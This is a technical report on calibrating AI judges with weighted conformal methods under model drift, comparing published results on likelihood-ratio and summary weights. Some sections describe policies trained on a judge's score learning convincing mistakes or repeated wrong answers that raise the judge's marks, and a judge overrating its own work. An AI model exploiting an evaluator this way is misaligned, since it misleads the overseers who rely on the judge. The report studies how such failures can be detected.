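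Suppose a developer labels ten responses to each of 100 prompts, with the 1,000-token drift. The normalised weights add up to 1 for each prompt, so the sample ESS is at least 100 even if one response dominates each prompt. The collapse now causes bias instead of a low ESS. Half of the deployed policy's responses have a weight above 148, but only 0.8% of prompts have such a response among their ten. These responses therefore receive at most 0.8% of the total weight, on average, when they should receive half. Labelling more prompts would eventually remove this bias if the weights were normalised over the whole calibration set, but it doesn't help when they are normalised within prompts. The bias then shrinks only if each prompt gets more responses, and that number has to grow exponentially with response length.

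The standard finite-sample guarantee no longer holds either. Its proof requires each calibration item's mass to be proportional to that item's own likelihood ratio, but here the mass also depends on the other nine responses. In addition, responses to the same prompt are not exchangeable with a response to a new prompt.

Normalising within prompts is more reasonable when the shift is small. Under best-of-4 selection with ten responses per prompt, it would, to first order, understate a 10% miss rate by about 1.6 percentage points if all the misses fell on the most heavily weighted responses, and by less otherwise.

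### When a new model writes more persuasive answers

Prompt weights fail in a simple way when the new model changes its style. Suppose a judge agrees with human reviewers on 95% of plain answers but only 70% of persuasive ones, because confident prose misleads it. The reference policy writes persuasively 10% of the time and the deployed policy 60% of the time, on the same prompts. The judge's overall agreement with people falls from

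0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

to

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

The prompts haven't changed, so prompt weights still report 92.5%. A developer who required 85% agreement would approve the judge when it should fail.

If the summary records whether an answer is persuasive, labels on persuasive answers get a weight of 6 and labels on plain answers get 0.44, and the weighting recovers the correct 80%. In practice, a classifier has to identify the persuasive answers. The middle row of the table assumes a classifier that flags 80% of persuasive answers and wrongly flags 10% of plain ones.

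| What the weights depend on | K_Z² | ESS of 1,000 labels | Reported agreement (true value 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 1 | 1,000 | 92.5% |
| An imperfect flag for persuasive answers | 1.9 | 535 | 88.6% |
| Whether the answer is persuasive | 3.8 | 265 | 80.0% |

The imperfect flag removes less than a third of the error, although it classifies most answers correctly. Over half of the answers it flags in the calibration set are plain, and the judge does well on those. In the deployed policy's output, over 90% of the flagged answers are persuasive. The judge's agreement on flagged answers therefore falls from 83% to 72%. This violates the assumption that the relationship is stable given Z, even though the judge's accuracy on each type of answer has not changed.

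The last row is also correct only if the deployed policy's persuasive answers are no more misleading than the old ones. If training has made them more misleading, so that the judge agrees with people on only 55% of them, the true agreement is 71%, but weighting by the summary still gives 80%. Comparisons between models have the same weakness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that sharing one calibration between two models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence.

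### Summaries based on the judge's own assessment

For an AI judge, an obvious summary is the judge's own reasons for its verdict. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a version of this approach, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*. They argue that weights based on the full text fail because the text contains too much that is irrelevant to the judge's errors. RoWCI converts each input into a structured state Z, designed to explain those errors, and applies weighted conformal calibration to the states. The coverage guarantee holds for Z if the relationship between the state and the correct score is stable. In tests where the evaluated model, the response policy or the topic changed, they report that coverage was more stable and closer to the target than with the other calibration methods they tried.

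*Range-GRPO*, an October 2026 preprint from the same group, uses RoWCI to recalibrate the judge throughout reinforcement learning. In its main experiments a 4-billion-parameter judge reads a problem together with eight responses to it and gives each response five marks of 0, 0.5 or 1:

- whether the judge could verify the answer independently;
- whether the reasoning supports the answer;
- whether the response meets the explicit requirements of the task;
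- how many of the other seven responses give the same answer;
- whether that answer has more support than any alternative.

These marks allow at most 243 states. The calibration set has 768 responses to 96 mathematics problems, with known correct answers in place of human verdicts. At each update on unlabelled problems, the current policy generates 768 new responses, and a classifier learns to distinguish their states from those of the original responses. The classifier's odds, adjusted for sample sizes, estimate w_Z. The procedure caps the weights at their 95th percentile, which adds some bias, and keeps the new item's mass at infinity. The correctness scores stay fixed throughout training, so the method needs no new labels.

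It assumes that the distribution of the correct score given the state stays roughly the same. That assumption is especially doubtful under reinforcement learning, because the reward comes from the state and the policy can raise it by reaching better-looking states without giving better answers. For example, if the policy learns to give the same wrong answer eight times, both agreement marks rise to 1. In the main experiments the problems also change, from mathematics to MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, so the relationship between the state and the correct score has to hold for new topics as well as a new policy.

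The published experiments don't test this. The main ones report the trained model's accuracy but not the coverage of the judge's intervals. With one training run per configuration, accuracy averaged 42.7% on mathematics and 56.6% on other subjects, compared with 40.6% and 52.9% for the strongest baseline. The coverage figures come from a toy task in which GPT-2-small, a small early language model, picks one of ten words. Coverage averaged 93.1% over three runs, against a target of 90%, and the intervals were 0.36 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. But the toy task involves no judge, and its state consists of word features such as frequency and number of meanings. Every method compared also built its weights by the same procedure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weighting.

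### Fixed groups whose shares are uncertain

*CS-WCP* (September 2026) uses a simpler summary, the item's group. Each item belongs to one of a few groups fixed in advance, and its weight is that group's share in deployment divided by the group's share in the calibration population. Because both shares are estimated from finite samples, the method computes an exact binomial confidence interval for each, which gives a range of possible weights for each group. A verdict enters the prediction set if any combination of weights within those ranges would admit it. This condition is linear in the weights, so the program can check it in one pass over the groups, using the upper end of a group's range where that helps admit the verdict and the lower end where it doesn't.

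The marginal coverage is at least

1 − α − δ_w − τ − κ.

Here δ_w, which the developer chooses, is the chance that at least one confidence interval misses the true share. κ measures how much the human verdict on a given item has changed, and is zero when only the policy differs. τ is the total variation distance between the deployed policy's responses and the reweighted calibration responses, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of responses. It measures the shift within groups, and unlabelled data can't bound it from above without further assumptions. For the majority summary in the 1,000-token case, τ is 0.84, so a nominal 90% guarantee would fall to at most 6%.

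In the experiments, judges decided whether an answer was correct. In 336 constructed shifts, the responses came from a mixture of three sources, and only the proportions changed, for example from 60/20/20 to 20/60/20. In that example, K_Z² is about 2.1 and τ is zero by design. In 336 natural shifts, the judge moved from one type of task to another, and a clustering algorithm formed three groups from text features. The target is 90% in every row except the one for the stricter threshold, which is set at 92.5%. A prediction set contains at most two verdicts.

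| Shift and method | Mean coverage | Transfers below 90% | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, no weights | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 |
| Constructed, exact weights | 96.4% | 27 | 1.70 |
| Constructed, CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 |
| Constructed, no weights, stricter threshold | 97.1% | 16 | 1.74 |
| Natural, no weights | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Natural, CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

On the constructed shifts, a stricter threshold without any weights does almost as well as CS-WCP. The advantage of CS-WCP is that a stated error budget determines how conservative it is, whereas the stricter threshold was chosen after looking at the results. CS-WCP returned a single verdict for only 25.6% of items, so about three quarters would go to a human.

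On the natural shifts, the sets are barely informative. CS-WCP's sets contained 1.87 verdicts on average. A rule that ignored the judge, returned both verdicts for a random 96.2% of items and returned nothing for the rest would have the same coverage with an average of 1.92. The paper proves that any method that guarantees 90% coverage, however the relationship between items and verdicts changes, must have an average set size of at least 1.8.

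In the constructed shifts, the groups were the three sources of the responses, and all three had labels. If a developer replaced the model, the new policy would be a fourth source without labels. The developer would then have to define groups by features that old and new responses share, such as length or refusals, and τ would no longer be zero.

### Weights on prompt embeddings

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, weight only the prompts. A separate model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together, and a classifier estimates how much more common each kind of prompt is in the new domain. They also replace the new item's own weight with the largest calibration weight, so all new items share one threshold, which a single unusual prompt can't make infinite.

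This replacement ties the threshold to the sample ESS. The mass at infinity provably lies between 1/(ESS + 1) and 1/(√ESS + 1), so at α = 0.1 the threshold is always infinite when the ESS is below 9 and finite when it is at least 81. Applied to sequence ratios, the rule would escalate everything in the typical 1,000-token case, because the largest weight is 27% of the total, which makes the mass at infinity 21%.

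Without the new item's weight, the exact coverage guarantee no longer holds. Coverage can fall below 1 − α by an amount that depends on how much the score distribution differs between the old and new prompts. Coverage stays close to the target if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, an older benchmark. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 combinations, with a coverage target of 90%. Without weights, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several did so on the median pair. Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and helped most where the shortfall had been worst, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger. The same model answered both sets of questions in each test, so the tests did not involve a change of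 policy. If a developer replaced the model and kept the prompts, the true prompt weights would all be 1, and the method would leave the calibration unchanged.

### Learning a threshold without computing the ratio

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, do not compute weights at all. They learn a threshold h that varies with the features of the item, by minimising

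mean loss on labelled items + λ · [mean of β²h² on old items − mean of 2βh on new items].

The loss is the pinball loss, which is smallest when h is the 1 − α quantile of the scores. The penalty, multiplied by λ, pulls βh towards the likelihood ratio r, where β is a scaling factor that the procedure also learns. Expanding the average of (βh − r)² over the old items shows why. The cross term contains the average of r·h over the old items, which equals the average of h over the new ones, and the r² term doesn't depend on h. The penalty can therefore be computed without r, so the method needs only unlabelled items from both sources.

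Coverage follows from the minimisation. If r is one of the functions that h can move towards, a small step from the minimum in that direction leaves the loss unchanged. The average of r · (hit − (1 − α)) over the old items is therefore zero, apart from an adjustment for the penalty, which can only raise coverage. Weighting by r turns an average over old items into one over new items, so coverage on the new items is at least 1 − α.

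For long responses, the calculation never uses an enormous weight, but the requirement on r is demanding. The conference slides *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* give a bound that subtracts (1 − α) times the average of |r − r_H|, where r_H is the closest approximation to r among the functions the method can use. If those are the functions of a summary Z, then r_H is w_Z. With the majority summary in the 1,000-token case, the subtracted term is about 1.5, so the bound is uninformative. The method doesn't need to estimate the ratio, but it still needs features that capture the shift.

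Joshi and colleagues tested their method on two tasks that don't involve text or an AI judge: predicting violent crime rates in US communities from 127 social and economic features, and classifying microscope images from different experimental batches. Its coverage was closer to the target than that of the existing methods they compared it with.

### Averaging over the responses themselves

Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, study systems that see a context, choose an action and then observe an outcome. For a language model these are the prompt, the response and the human verdict. Their weight for a prompt x and verdict v is

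P(v | x, deployed policy) / P(v | x, reference policy),

the change in how often people would give that verdict to the model's answer. It is the average of w over the reference policy's responses to x that received verdict v, so the summary is the prompt together with the verdict. Since the verdict is unknown for a new item, the procedure computes a separate threshold for each candidate verdict.

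This method's score depends only on the prompt and the verdict, so it is a function of the summary, and the assumption of a stable relationship given Z holds automatically. With exact weights, marginal coverage is at least 1 − α. However, the resulting set predicts how people will rate the policy's next answer to a prompt before anyone has seen that answer. An AI judge has to assess a particular response, and once the score depends on that response, the assumption is needed again.

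The weights are also hard to obtain because they require the share of the deployed policy's answers that people would accept, which is much of what the labels were meant to measure. Taufiq and colleagues fit a model of the outcome for each action and average its predictions over simulated actions from both policies. Coverage can then fall below its target by up to half the mean absolute error of the weights. For language models, the natural outcome model would be the judge, so its errors on persuasive answers would also affect the weights.

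In a simulation with four actions and 5,000 calibration points, ordinary calibration had 85% coverage at the largest shift, below the 90% target. The estimated weights raised coverage to 91%, with intervals 9.97 wide on average, compared with 9.59 for exact weights. An importance-sampling method that weights each action individually had 94% coverage, but its intervals were 43 wide, partly because it gives every context the same interval. In a second experiment, the system recommended one of five websites and predicted its relevance grade. Coverage stayed between 89% and 91% as the policy changed. However, even the largest change made no action more than 1.8 times as likely, so the full ratio would also have worked well.

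### How detailed to make the summary

Adding features to a summary can only raise K_Z². It usually reduces the bias, but not always, because the effects of two omitted features may have cancelled out. The limit for the full ratio, a K² of about 10 with 1,000 labels, applies to K_Z² too. The best features to include are those with which the judge's error rate varies most and whose frequency the new policy has changed. The old labels show how the error rate varies, and unlabelled responses from both policies show how the frequencies have changed.

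A small number of labels on the deployed policy's responses can then catch a large failure. In the persuasive-answer example, prompt weights predict that the judge will disagree with people on 7.5% of responses, but the true rate is 20%. Suppose the developer labels 60 new responses and flags a failure if there are nine or more disagreements. This test would flag a failure 87% of the time at the true rate, and only 3% of the time if the prediction were right. Smaller errors take many more labels to detect. If the summary predicts 80% agreement and the true rate is 75%, the developer would need about 400 labels to detect the difference with 80% probability.

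## What the evidence says about model drift and the stability of judge errors

Weighting by the full ratio is practical only if the deployed policy has stayed close to the reference policy. A summary can be used instead, but the weights are accurate only if the judge makes the same errors on responses with the same summary, whichever policy wrote them. Whether these conditions hold depends on the models and the judge, so a developer has to measure both. Published measurements suggest that drift is often too large for the full ratio to be practical on long responses, and that a judge's errors stay fairly similar when the model changes but much less reliably so when the task changes. None of the studies that compared errors across models or tasks trained a policy against the judge, and errors are most likely to change under that kind of training.

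### How much drift 1,000 labels allow

For 1,000 labels, the limit of about 10 on K² corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.15 nats over the whole response. This conversion uses K² = exp(2·KL), which assumes even drift and a roughly normal log w. Longer responses allow less divergence per token.

| Tokens in the response | Largest KL per token | Same drift as a change in an even two-word choice | K² at 0.001 nats per token |
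|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0058 nats | 50% to 55.4% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 nats | 50% to 52.4% | 7.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 nats | 50% to 51.1% | 22,000 |

For a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per answer, a one-percentage-point change in the probabilities of every 50/50 choice uses up the whole allowance. The table is too optimistic for a policy with a rare new behavior, because K² can then be far above exp(2·KL).

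The studies below measured drift in units other than K², such as the share of tokens that changed or the effective sample size (ESS) of the weights. Converting their results to K² requires assumptions about how the drift is distributed.

### From a base model to a tuned one

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the next-token distributions of language models before and after reinforcement learning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference that never exceeds log 2. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions under one training recipe, DAPO, and at more than 98% under another, SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in token probabilities. In a controlled comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, a tighter limit on those increases confined the drift to fewer token positions.

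How much sparse drift helps the full ratio depends on the size of the remaining changes. In a 1,000-token response, 2% of positions is 20 tokens. If the probabilities at each of those positions shifted from 50/50 to 60/40 and nothing else changed, K² would be 2.2. If they shifted to 90/10 instead, K² would be about 20,000, almost the same as in the 1,000-token case used throughout this report. With changes at 17% of positions, even the 60/40 shift gives a K² of about 790.

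The chi-square divergence can also be large when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is near zero. Suppose tuning raises one word's probability from one in a million to 1%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0035 nats, but the chi-square divergence is 100. The sparsity figures therefore don't show whether a typical tuned model has a K² of 2 or of many thousands.

### Whole-response weights in a judge study

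*Causal Judge Evaluation* gives the most direct measurement. Its reference policy, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the study weighted those answers by the full sequence ratio for each of four new policies. The middle column gives the reported percentages as numbers of responses. The last column gives the share of the reference policy's answers that were typical of the new policy. An answer is typical if its average log-probability per token under the new policy falls in the range that holds 90% of the new policy's own answers.

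| New policy | Sample ESS of 4,961 answers | Old answers typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 1,300 | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 30 | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35 | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 20 | 25.6% |

The second row involves no training at all. A new system prompt was enough to reduce nearly 5,000 answers to the equivalent of 30.

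Taken at face value, the last three rows imply a K² of about 140 to 250. The sample ESS tends to overstate the true value, so K² could be much higher. However, part of the loss comes from errors in the probabilities, since the first row should have shown an ESS of 4,961. If those errors were independent of the drift, they would account for a factor of about 3.8 and leave a K² of roughly 37 to 66, which is still well above 10.

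A yes/no summary that records only whether an answer is typical would have a K_Z² between 1.7 and 4.3 for these three policies. That would preserve between 230 and 600 effective labels out of 1,000, but the result would be accurate only if the judge's errors were stable.

In the same study, smoothing the weights by fitting them as rising or falling functions of the judge's score raised the ESS for the three policies to between 82% and 95% of the sample. The weighted estimates still put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The smoothed weights were close to equal, so the estimate for every new policy was probably near the old policy's average score, with very little correction despite the high ESS. Generating new answers from each policy and scoring them with a calibrated judge, with an adjustment for length, ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

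### Successive checkpoints

Smaller updates should cause less drift, and reinforcement learning can be used to test this. Many training systems use one copy of the model to generate responses and another to learn from them, so the generating copy falls a few updates behind. The system can correct for this delay with the same likelihood ratio used in calibration.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using responses generated by a copy of the model up to ten updates old. They weighted whole responses and capped the weights at 8. The ESS fell first, then the KL divergence between the copy and the current model rose sharply, and the reward and test accuracy dropped. In a task with longer, multi-turn responses, training with a capped whole-response ratio collapsed at a lag of only two updates. They kept training stable by scaling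 each update in proportion to the square root of the ESS and using a baseline that reduces the variance of the updates.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examined the ratios for single tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles while the generating copy kept its original weights. By the 11th update, the ESS of the token ratios had fallen below half the number of tokens. A normal approximation had predicted that this would happen three updates later, and they attribute the difference to the heavy tail of the ratios.

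An ESS of one half means an average chi-square divergence of about 1 per token, 100 times the value in the earlier examples. The effect on whole responses depends on how the divergence is spread across tokens. If every token in a 100-token response had a divergence of 1, K² would be 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. If one token had a divergence of 100 and the others had none, K² would be 101. Both values are too large for 1,000 labels. However, these models were small and trained with a high learning rate, so 11 updates in another training run could cause much less drift.

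Other reinforcement learning papers report the same problem. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) describes updates in which a few responses dominate and the ESS falls below the batch size. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls uncapped weights infeasible because long responses produce extreme ratios, and finds that capping or discarding the largest ratios sometimes only delays the collapse. Calibration is less vulnerable than training in one respect. A developer computes a calibration threshold once, whereas a bad training update changes the model that produces the next update, so errors can build on each other.

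Some training methods avoid extreme ratios by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is w to the power 1/T for a response of T tokens. In the 1,000-token case, this makes the weights almost equal and brings the ESS of 1,000 labels back to nearly 1,000. But the geometric mean isn't a likelihood ratio, so weighting by it doesn't convert averages under the reference policy into averages under the deployed one. An ESS computed from these weights is not evidence that the full ratio would work.

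### When two programs disagree about the probabilities

Developers usually generate text with one program and train the model with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the mismatch is particularly severe in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components.

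The average disagreement may be harmless. *LongCat-Next* (2026) found that, during one multimodal model's training, the generating and training programs typically gave a token probabilities that differed by about 0.001. Differences that small would add less than 1% to K² over 1,000 choices between two equally likely tokens. But single tokens sometimes had a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and only about 0.01 in the training program. If a developer used the training program's figure as the reference policy's probability, one such token would make the response's weight 40 times too large.

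This problem probably explains why the identical model in *Causal Judge Evaluation* had an ESS of only 26%. The paper suggests three possible causes: differences in tokenization, random variation in the commercial interface, and differences between generating and scoring. If the errors in log w were roughly normal, a standard deviation of 1.2 nats for a whole response would be enough to cause this loss.

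Li and colleagues separate the disagreement into two parts by having the training program compute each token's probability under the weights that generated it. One part comes from numerical differences between the programs and the other from updates to the model. In their experiments, the numerical part stayed roughly constant while the part from updates grew with training. Their list of preventable errors suggests that a developer should store the token identifiers as well as the probabilities actually used in sampling, because dividing the finished text into tokens again can produce a different sequence. The developer should also generate and score with numerical settings that match as closely as possible.

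The relevant policies for calibration are the ones whose outputs users and labellers see. If a developer serves a compressed, low-precision copy of a model, that copy is the deployed policy, and the likelihood ratio should use its probabilities.

A developer can check the software by scoring the labelled responses again under the reference policy and dividing the new probabilities by the stored ones. Every weight should be 1, so any loss of ESS comes from the software, and the developer should fix the error before measuring drift. This check also detects errors that average out in the mean of w.

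### The same judge with new models

Jung and colleagues provide the best evidence with human labels. They divided Chatbot Arena into two parts that shared no evaluated models, calibrated the judges on one part and tested them on the other. They used no weights and otherwise kept the settings of their main experiment, so at least 90% of splits should meet the target. The table gives the results over 1,000 random splits.

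| Target agreement with humans | Average agreement | Items accepted | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The guarantee held at every level, but the acceptance rate at the 85% target fell from 63.2% without the shift to 55.4% with it.

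This is a favourable test because each part contained responses from several models. Two random groups of models have much in common, and one model's unusual habits have little effect on a group's average. A developer who replaces one model with another doesn't benefit from this averaging.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* fitted a curve that converted the scores of a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, into those of GPT-5, which stood in for human reviewers. It then checked whether the curve's average error was zero on each new policy. The curve passed for the identical model, the different system prompt and the 405B model. For the deliberately unhelpful policy, it overestimated average quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

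Weighting for the different system prompt or the larger model left only about 30 to 35 effective answers, yet the old calibration worked for both without any weights. The unhelpful policy had a similarly low ESS, but the old calibration failed badly for it. The size of the drift therefore did not predict whether the judge's errors would change. In the two cases that passed, weighting by the full ratio would have effectively discarded nearly all the labels to correct an undetectable average error.

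The test can miss errors in two ways. GPT-5 may share some of the cheap judge's biases, and errors common to both would not show up. Overestimates on some responses can also cancel out underestimates on others, giving an average error of zero, but these errors would still affect a coverage guarantee. The study suggests checking each tenth of the score range separately when the average isn't enough.

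The same study measured how a change in the mix of outcomes affects the estimates. In a separate experiment on pairs of responses, the first response won 51% of the comparisons in the test set. When it won only 30% in the calibration set, the calibrated estimate was too low by 0.14. A correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity was within 0.007 of the truth on average. The experiment favored that correction because only the share of wins changed. The error of 0.14 is still relevant to a developer whose new model is much better or worse than the old one.

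### The same judge with new tasks

A change of task is harder to handle, because a judge's errors can vary greatly between tasks even when the judge and the texts stay the same. In the results of Sheng and colleagues, the method that gave intervals 0.69 points wide for the consistency of summaries needed intervals 2.62 points wide for the coherence of summaries from the same collection. Intervals calibrated for consistency would therefore be much too narrow for coherence.

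Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied how well corrections to a judge's probabilities transfer between tasks. Thirteen judges gave the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. For each judge, the researchers fitted a correction in one area and applied it in another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Most correctness labels came from fixed rules, such as whether a number matched the right answer or a program passed its tests, rather than from human reviewers.

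The next table covers the main group of 448 transfers. A temperature correction has one adjustable number and a Platt correction has two.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score (lower is better) | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt, fitted in one other area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted in one other area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted in all other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
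| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new area gave the best average result and the fewest failures. Pooling labels from all the other areas came close on average but made results worse almost twice as often. For four stronger judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the Platt correction from another area made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. These judges gave better probabilities to begin with, so an unsuitable correction could do more harm.

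Afrin and Shihab also tried weighting the old labels. A classifier could tell questions from the two areas apart almost perfectly, so hardly any old question resembled the new ones. After capping, the weights were nearly equal, with an ESS of 23.9 out of 24, and the weighted correction performed the same as the unweighted one. This is a real-data example of the new-style failure described in the section on diagnostics. A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because the same software recovered nearly all of the possible improvement in a constructed test where the areas overlapped.

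Similar accuracy on the old and new tasks doesn't show that a correction will transfer well. The correlation between the gap in accuracy and the harm from a transferred Platt correction was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also construct two new tasks with identical judge scores and accuracy, and a transferred correction is perfect on one but wrong by 0.5 on the other.

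The audit is less informative about a change of model. The researchers used the second model's answers to repeat the whole experiment, and did not calibrate on one model's answers and test on the other's. Each area also had only 40 questions, so results for individual transfers are noisy.

In the *CS-WCP* experiments, unweighted coverage was lower when the task changed than when the mixture of response sources did. A check on labelled data detected a change in the share of correct answers within groups in 71 of the 336 task transfers and in none of the 336 mixture transfers. This rough comparison supports the view that new tasks are a problem, but it can't show that an entirely new model is safe, because every source in the mixture transfers had labels.

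### When training seeks out the judge's errors

In all these experiments, the new responses came from models that were not rewarded for misleading the judge. Developers introduce that reward when they train a model to maximize the judge's score.

In theory, this need not make a summary unstable. Under best-of-N selection by the judge's score, or under the ideal policy for a reward with a KL penalty, the weight w for a given prompt depends only on the score. Among responses to the same prompt with the same score, the proportion of good and bad responses is then the same under the new policy as under the old one. The overall error rate can still rise, because high scores become more common and some of them are mistakes, but weighting by the prompt and the score would correct for this.

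Real training doesn't follow the ideal formula exactly. Updates that reward one misleading response also change the probabilities of many others, and the policy may start producing convincing mistakes that the reference policy almost never produced. Those mistakes would have the same scores as good answers, so weighting by the score would not distinguish the two.

Nobody has measured how much error training on a judge's score adds for a given KL divergence, but there are measurements from related situations. The unhelpful policy shows that a policy with unusual goals can produce an error of 0.31 without being trained against the judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* also had GPT-4o-mini assess its own solutions to programming problems, with test results as the correct answers. Even after calibration, the judge overrated its own solutions by 0.065 on average.

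### The experiment that would settle the choice

The missing experiment would apply every method to the same prompts, judge and labels at several known divergences. It needs a reference policy and two series of checkpoints, one trained on a reward that doesn't involve the judge, such as tests of whether an answer is correct, and the other trained on the judge's score. Researchers could save checkpoints when the KL divergence per response reaches 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 nats. With even drift, K² would be 1.6, 2.7, 7.4, 55 and 22,000 at these checkpoints, a range over which the full ratio goes from losing relatively little effective sample size to being useless. Researchers should estimate the divergences from fresh responses, after the software check described above.

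Human reviewers, unaware of which model wrote each response, would label 5,000 responses from the reference policy and 1,000 from each of the ten checkpoints, for a total of 15,000. With 1,000 labels per checkpoint, the standard error of a 90% coverage estimate is about one percentage point. The researchers would repeatedly draw calibration sets of 1,000 from the reference labels and apply each method:

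- no weights, with both the usual threshold and a stricter one;
- the full ratio;
- the ratio capped at a fixed maximum;
- weights based on a summary fixed in advance;
- 100 labels from the new policy itself, set aside from the test.

For each method, they would report average coverage, the share of calibration sets with coverage below 90%, the share of items escalated, and the error rate among accepted verdicts.

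The same labels could be used to test whether the judge's errors are stable. With four summary groups of equal size, each checkpoint has 250 labels per group and the reference policy has 1,250. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the reference policy's responses in a group, the test would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% at a checkpoint. Detecting smaller changes would require more labels or fewer groups.

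If error rates within the groups stayed the same in both series, summary weights would be the best choice for long responses. If they changed only in the series trained on the judge's score, developers could use summary weights for ordinary updates but would need new labels after training on that score. If they changed in both series, developers could use the full ratio only for short responses with little drift, and would need new labels for everything else. The unweighted methods are an important control because *Causal Judge Evaluation* found two large policy changes that needed no correction on average.

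A cheaper first version could reuse the data from that study, which includes GPT-5 scores for all of its roughly 25,000 responses. The study's policies are either identical to the reference or so different from it that the effective sample size is less than 1% of the number of responses. Testing policies between these extremes, where the choice of method matters most, would require new checkpoints.
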